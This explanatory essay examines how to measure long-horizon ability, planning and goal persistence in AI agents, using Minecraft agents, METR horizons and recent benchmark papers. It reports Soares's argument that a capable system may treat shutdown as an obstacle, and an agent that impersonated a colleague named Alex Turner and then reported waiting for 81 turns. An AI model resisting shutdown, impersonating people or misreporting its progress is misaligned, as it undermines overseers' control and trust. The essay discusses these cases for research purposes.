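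A probe could predict an agent's next subgoal from its inventory without detecting any plan. For example, an agent with a stone pickaxe and no iron is likely to look for iron ore next. Researchers would have to train a second probe on only the screen and the inventory, and show that the first probe does better. The foresight test would suit this comparison well, particularly in cases where two agents have the same inventory but go on to do different things.

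Interventions also have to be made when the agent is uncertain what to do. Jucys and colleagues switched off 8,192 outputs of VPT's attention heads, one at a time, and found meaningful effects only at such moments. With a tree straight ahead, the agent often attacks with a probability above 99.99%, and switching off any single output did not change that. An agent at the top of a mine shaft is more likely to be undecided. If strengthening the activity that predicts wood-gathering sent it back to the trees, that would be good evidence that the plan affects its behaviour.

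All this requires access to the network's internals, which OpenAI has released for VPT. Outsiders don't have that access for commercial language models, but a tester could edit the text these models work from instead. The agents of Su and colleagues keep their current plan in a file, so a tester could delete a later step from it and see whether the agent still prepares for that step.

### Using the world as memory

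People also use their surroundings as a memory aid. A cook looks at the counter to see which ingredients are already chopped, and a Minecraft player checks the inventory, but we don't conclude that they have no goal. Jucys and colleagues compare VPT to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces. Even though he couldn't remember how a piece began, it would be odd to say he wasn't trying to play it.

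An agent's weights can give it a lasting tendency to work towards something even if it keeps no plan in memory, so VPT's 6.4-second memory doesn't prove that it has no goals. But a long performance also proves little about planning, just as a well-practised pianist can play a whole piece without having to work out the next bar.

Making a record for later use, such as a shopping list, takes some foresight. Reading the inventory in Minecraft doesn't require the same foresight, because the game updates it whether or not the player has thought ahead. Some language-model agents write their own notes, which is more like writing the list. A tester could check whether such an agent writes down the position of a diamond it can't mine yet, and whether it comes back once it has an iron pickaxe.

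## Choosing the measure that fits the claim

Somebody who cites a diamond as evidence of long-horizon ability may be making any of four claims:

1. Reinforcement learning can find behaviour whose payoff is far off.
2. The system can carry out long tasks reliably.
3. The system plans many decisions ahead.
4. The system holds a goal over time and bends its behaviour to it.

The second and third claims can each hold without the other. A chess program looks many moves ahead even if it only has to choose one, so it can satisfy the third claim without the second. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps of a plan that the researchers supplied, which supports the second claim but not the third.

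| Claim | Measures that fit | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant payoffs | Delay between action and reward, discount horizon, learning difficulty | Treating the length of the episode as the delay |
| 2. Reliable execution | Human-time length, success rate at that length, stage success rates | Treating one success, or the best run, as reliability |
| 3. Planning ahead | Choice points, planning depth | Treating a long chain of subgoals, or a written plan, as look-ahead |
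| 4. Holding a goal | Recovery from new obstacles, response to a changed goal | Treating a long run as persistence |

### Evidence for each claim

To test the first claim, a team would have to change the rewards, because the claim is about a training method and can't be settled by watching the finished agent. For example, the team could stop rewarding the furnace, so that the agent has to learn to build one from the later reward for an iron ingot. If the agent still learns to smelt, the team can also remove the reward for iron ore, and continue until learning fails. The longest gap between rewards, in seconds, at which the agent still learned is a fair measure of how distant a reward the method can find. The agent has to start without demonstrations, because a policy that imitates people may build furnaces before it has earned any reward.

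The second claim needs a success rate from many fresh episodes, and the number of episodes depends on what "reliably" means. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time needs 299 successes with no failures, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. METR gives a similar figure for its own measure, which would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Some tasks are only worth automating at success rates above 98%, so a 50% time horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task.

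For the third claim, a short task can be better evidence than a long one. The task has to show a change in present behaviour that only a later need can explain, as in the wood-gathering test. One such decision, repeated over enough episodes, is stronger evidence of planning than 20 minutes of digging.

To test the fourth claim, the tester has to interfere with the agent during a run. In an invented example, an agent finds a diamond in 60 of 100 ordinary runs from a given starting point. In another 100 runs, the tester takes away its pickaxe after five minutes and extends the time limit by as long as a replacement should take. If the agent finds a diamond in 45 of these, its success rate is 75% of what it was in the ordinary runs. The result is stronger evidence if the agent never met that obstacle in training. The tester can also offer a temptation, such as a nearby reward that leads away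 from the diamond, or change the goal. If the new goal is a bed, the agent should stop looking for iron.

The closest existing tests may be those in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which uses simple computer-generated tasks to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability makes them good at the repairs.

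### Why success on long tasks might be a sign of goals

The fourth claim carries the most weight in arguments about AI risk. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it more or less follows from success on long tasks. His essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) reasons roughly as follows:

1. A long-horizon task means steering a large and complicated world into a particular state that is hard to reach.
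2. The world keeps producing obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. A system that wanders off towards a new target at every obstacle won't reliably reach the one it started with.
4. A system that does succeed is therefore probably one that finds a way past each obstacle and turns back towards the same target.

Soares calls this turning back "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, without making any claim about what goes on inside the system. A blender doesn't want to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say it has a goal.

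His examples of long-horizon tasks are new large-scale engineering projects and long book series with a lot of foreshadowing. He says that chess has a longer horizon than some other tasks, although a player makes only a few dozen moves in a typical game. A step count can't meet his standard, because a system could take 24,000 steps without a surprise that would make it turn back.

Soares adds that the target may differ from the one the designers trained for. Early humans acted as though they wanted as many descendants as possible, but people later invented birth control. Similarly, an agent that reliably reaches diamonds may be pursuing only the next reward. He also warns that a system good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

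In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) says a system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make plans towards its objectives and then carries them out. A high step count is neither necessary nor sufficient under this definition, and a plan can be for a single action. MuZero qualifies because it learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. Carlsmith leaves the question open for AlphaStar, which plays the war game StarCraft. It carries out complex strategies over long periods, but he can't tell whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions and acts on them.

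Carlsmith expects planning to be especially useful in complex, unfamiliar environments that offer few chances for trial and error. These conditions are a better guide to how much planning a task requires than its length is. Each DreamerV3 agent had 100 million steps of trial and error, or about 58 days of play, so it needed to plan much less than an agent that gets one attempt at the same task.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, breaks goal-directed agency down into six traits, all of which come in degrees:

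- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between them by their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choice takes account of effects that are far away in space or time.
- **Coherence:** all its parts work towards the plan it has chosen.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

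A long horizon is an aspect of scale, and it depends on the effects that the system takes into account, not on how many actions it performs. An agent that took 24,000 actions, each for its effect in the next second, would score close to zero. Ngo also distinguishes an agent's goals from the results that its designers, or evolution, selected it to produce. Insects, for example, help run complex societies by instinct, without having the society's good as a goal.

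### Habits and obstacles in one episode

The opposing view is that a long sequence of actions can be a chain of short habits, so its length doesn't show that anything in the system aims at the final result. Ngo gives the example of humans, who came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored slightly further than before. Critics of Soares's essay made a similar point about his foreshadowing example. They argued that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then plant hints of it, and that none of these steps seems especially hard.

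Carlsmith argues that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, so finding simple rules inside a system doesn't settle whether the system as a whole is planning. The rules for planning a trip might also look like reflexes if you examined them one at a time.

Soares would reply that habits break down when something unexpected happens. Minecraft has some surprises, since every episode has a new landscape. We can test this reply with an invented episode in a set-up like VPT's, where play continues after a death. The agent follows only the inventory rules. For example, when it has a stone pickaxe and nothing to smelt or craft, it digs for iron ore.

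| What happens | What the rules make the agent do |
|---|---|
| There are no trees nearby at the start | Wander until it sees one, then chop |
| A hostile creature drives it away from the iron ore | Return to digging for iron, since it still has its stone pickaxe |
| It falls into lava and loses everything | Start again with wood |
| It is underground with three iron ingots but no sticks | Dig for more iron until time runs out |

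The agent doesn't foresee any of the first three obstacles, but it gets past all of them. An observer would see it return to the same path each time, which is wanting in Soares's sense, at least to a small degree. Yet the diamond doesn't affect its decisions until the agent has an iron pickaxe.

These rules can't make an agent that runs short of sticks climb back to the surface for wood. But training could also have taught it a rule for missing sticks, so the climb is good evidence of a held goal only if the shortage is new to the agent.

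Random worlds mostly supply obstacles that are new in the episode but familiar from training. Each DreamerV3 agent trained for at least 2,777 episodes. If an obstacle turns up in one episode in 100, the agent will have met it about 28 times. If it turns up in one in 10,000, the chance that the agent has met it even once is only

1 − 0.9999^2777 ≈ 24%.

The reply therefore counts against the idea that an agent could succeed with a fixed list of key presses. It is much weaker against the idea that the agent relies on habits learned across thousands of different worlds. Rare obstacles are better evidence than common ones, and changes a tester invents, such as a new recipe, are better still.

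Language models raise a further difficulty, because the same model may be equally good at finding a route to a diamond or to a bed, depending on the request. Critics of Soares's essay argue that such a model can be a good tool for long tasks without wanting anything itself. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since a system can plan towards a task when it has one and have no objectives otherwise. A run with a fixed prompt can show that the model, together with the software around it, held a goal for that run, but not that the model has a goal of its own that it would carry into the next run.

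Even a lasting goal wouldn't determine how the system treats people who get in its way. A review posted below Soares's essay points out that an AI system could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict.

### What recent papers mean by a long task

Research on language-model agents has begun to separate a task's length from its structure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part of a simple job is failing at a short task. They define a task's *intrinsic horizon* as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones online has an intrinsic horizon of eight. A separate measure, *compositional depth*, counts nested subgoals or branches. It is 1 for a plain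 sequence, however long, and 3 for their example of a task with a condition, two alternative plans and a final merge.

However, the team lengthens tasks by adding sub-tasks, so length and level of composition rise together in its experiments. One of its methods joins independent tasks into a single workflow, which METR would count as several short tasks. The team reports that planning and memory errors make up a larger share of failures as tasks grow, but it can't tell from this design whether length or structure is responsible.

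*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It describes long-horizon work as work in which later activities depend on earlier outputs, but it gives the size of its 1,050 business tasks in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The tasks range from 64,000 to a million tokens. A token count has much the same weakness as an action count, since reading one long document can use more tokens than making ten difficult decisions. The results are still relevant to the fourth claim. On larger tasks, agents more often submitted a failed final answer with a lot of work unfinished, even though they could have made more tool calls.

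*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, defines a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires. It distinguishes the horizon from how much text a model can consider at once and from whether the system keeps information between steps. The distinction is useful for agents with small memories, but the horizon is still measured as a step count.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call a task long-horizon if its outcome depends on keeping track of the situation, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. They reject any single count as the measure. They also distinguish the *required* horizon from the *realised* one, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

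One of their examples shows that the length of a run can be misleading, because an agent can stay on a task for a long time without adapting its behaviour to the goal. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent.

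The team also had Claude, a language model, annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the final failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The fourth claim requires this kind of evidence, which shows whether agents change course when they have reason to. But the sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice a problem and recover.

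### Separating work from depth

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) draws the most careful distinction between a task's work and its depth. In the tasks it studies, an agent types commands into a computer terminal. A task's *work* is the number of operations it requires. Its *depth* is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the result of one before it can choose the next. Installing 50 unrelated programs involves a lot of work but little depth, because an agent can write all the commands in one turn. Repairing a system involves more depth when each error message reveals the next fault.

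To estimate a task's depth, the team tells an agent its turn limit and stops it at that limit. The team repeats this with limits from 1 to 80, using two models, and records the smallest limit at which either model succeeds. In four collections of automatically generated tasks, 94% of the tasks the team counted as solved had a depth of 3 or less. One collection's creators had reported an average of 16.3 turns per task, but its median depth was 1, so a model could typically complete a task without reading any output.

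The 94% covers only 296 of the 610 generated tasks the team sampled, because a task that no model solves has no measured depth. The unsolved tasks may well be deeper. Still, depth does seem to be related to difficulty. On 105 tasks people had written or reviewed, other models did worse on the deeper ones even after the team adjusted for the amount of work (rank correlation −0.31). Once the team knew a task's depth, the number of turns a model took without a limit added no information about the task's difficulty.

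Nobody appears to have measured the diamond task this way, but the hand-written agent from the 2021 MineRL contest suggests a possible result. Its programmers had decided everything except the tree-chopping in advance. If a language model could write a program like that in one reply, with a tree-chopping skill available, the measured depth could be 1, while the task's dependency depth is 10. The two figures differ because a program can check whether the agent has enough cobblestone, so that dependency doesn't require another decision from the model.

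Depth in this sense doesn't measure planning depth. An agent that writes all its commands in advance can't complete a task with high depth, but an agent could complete one with a depth of 40 by reading each error message and fixing that error, without ever thinking two errors ahead. Treating depth as a measure of planning repeats the mistake that people make with action counts.

### Human time and autonomy

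Human time has a similar limit when people use it to measure autonomy. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because the models interpret images poorly. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On the SWE-Lancer benchmark, OpenAI found that a model's success rate didn't correlate with a job's pay, which should roughly track the hours the job took.

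*How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon might add little information beyond a model's accuracy on the benchmark. If so, the horizon is mainly that accuracy score converted into hours. It would still be useful for the second claim, but it would not test planning or persistence any more directly than the score does.

METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, which removes some of the obstacles Soares has in mind. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but none of METR's tasks include a continuing exchange with a person. METR therefore says its tasks couldn't settle whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the feedback a person usually gets from a manager.
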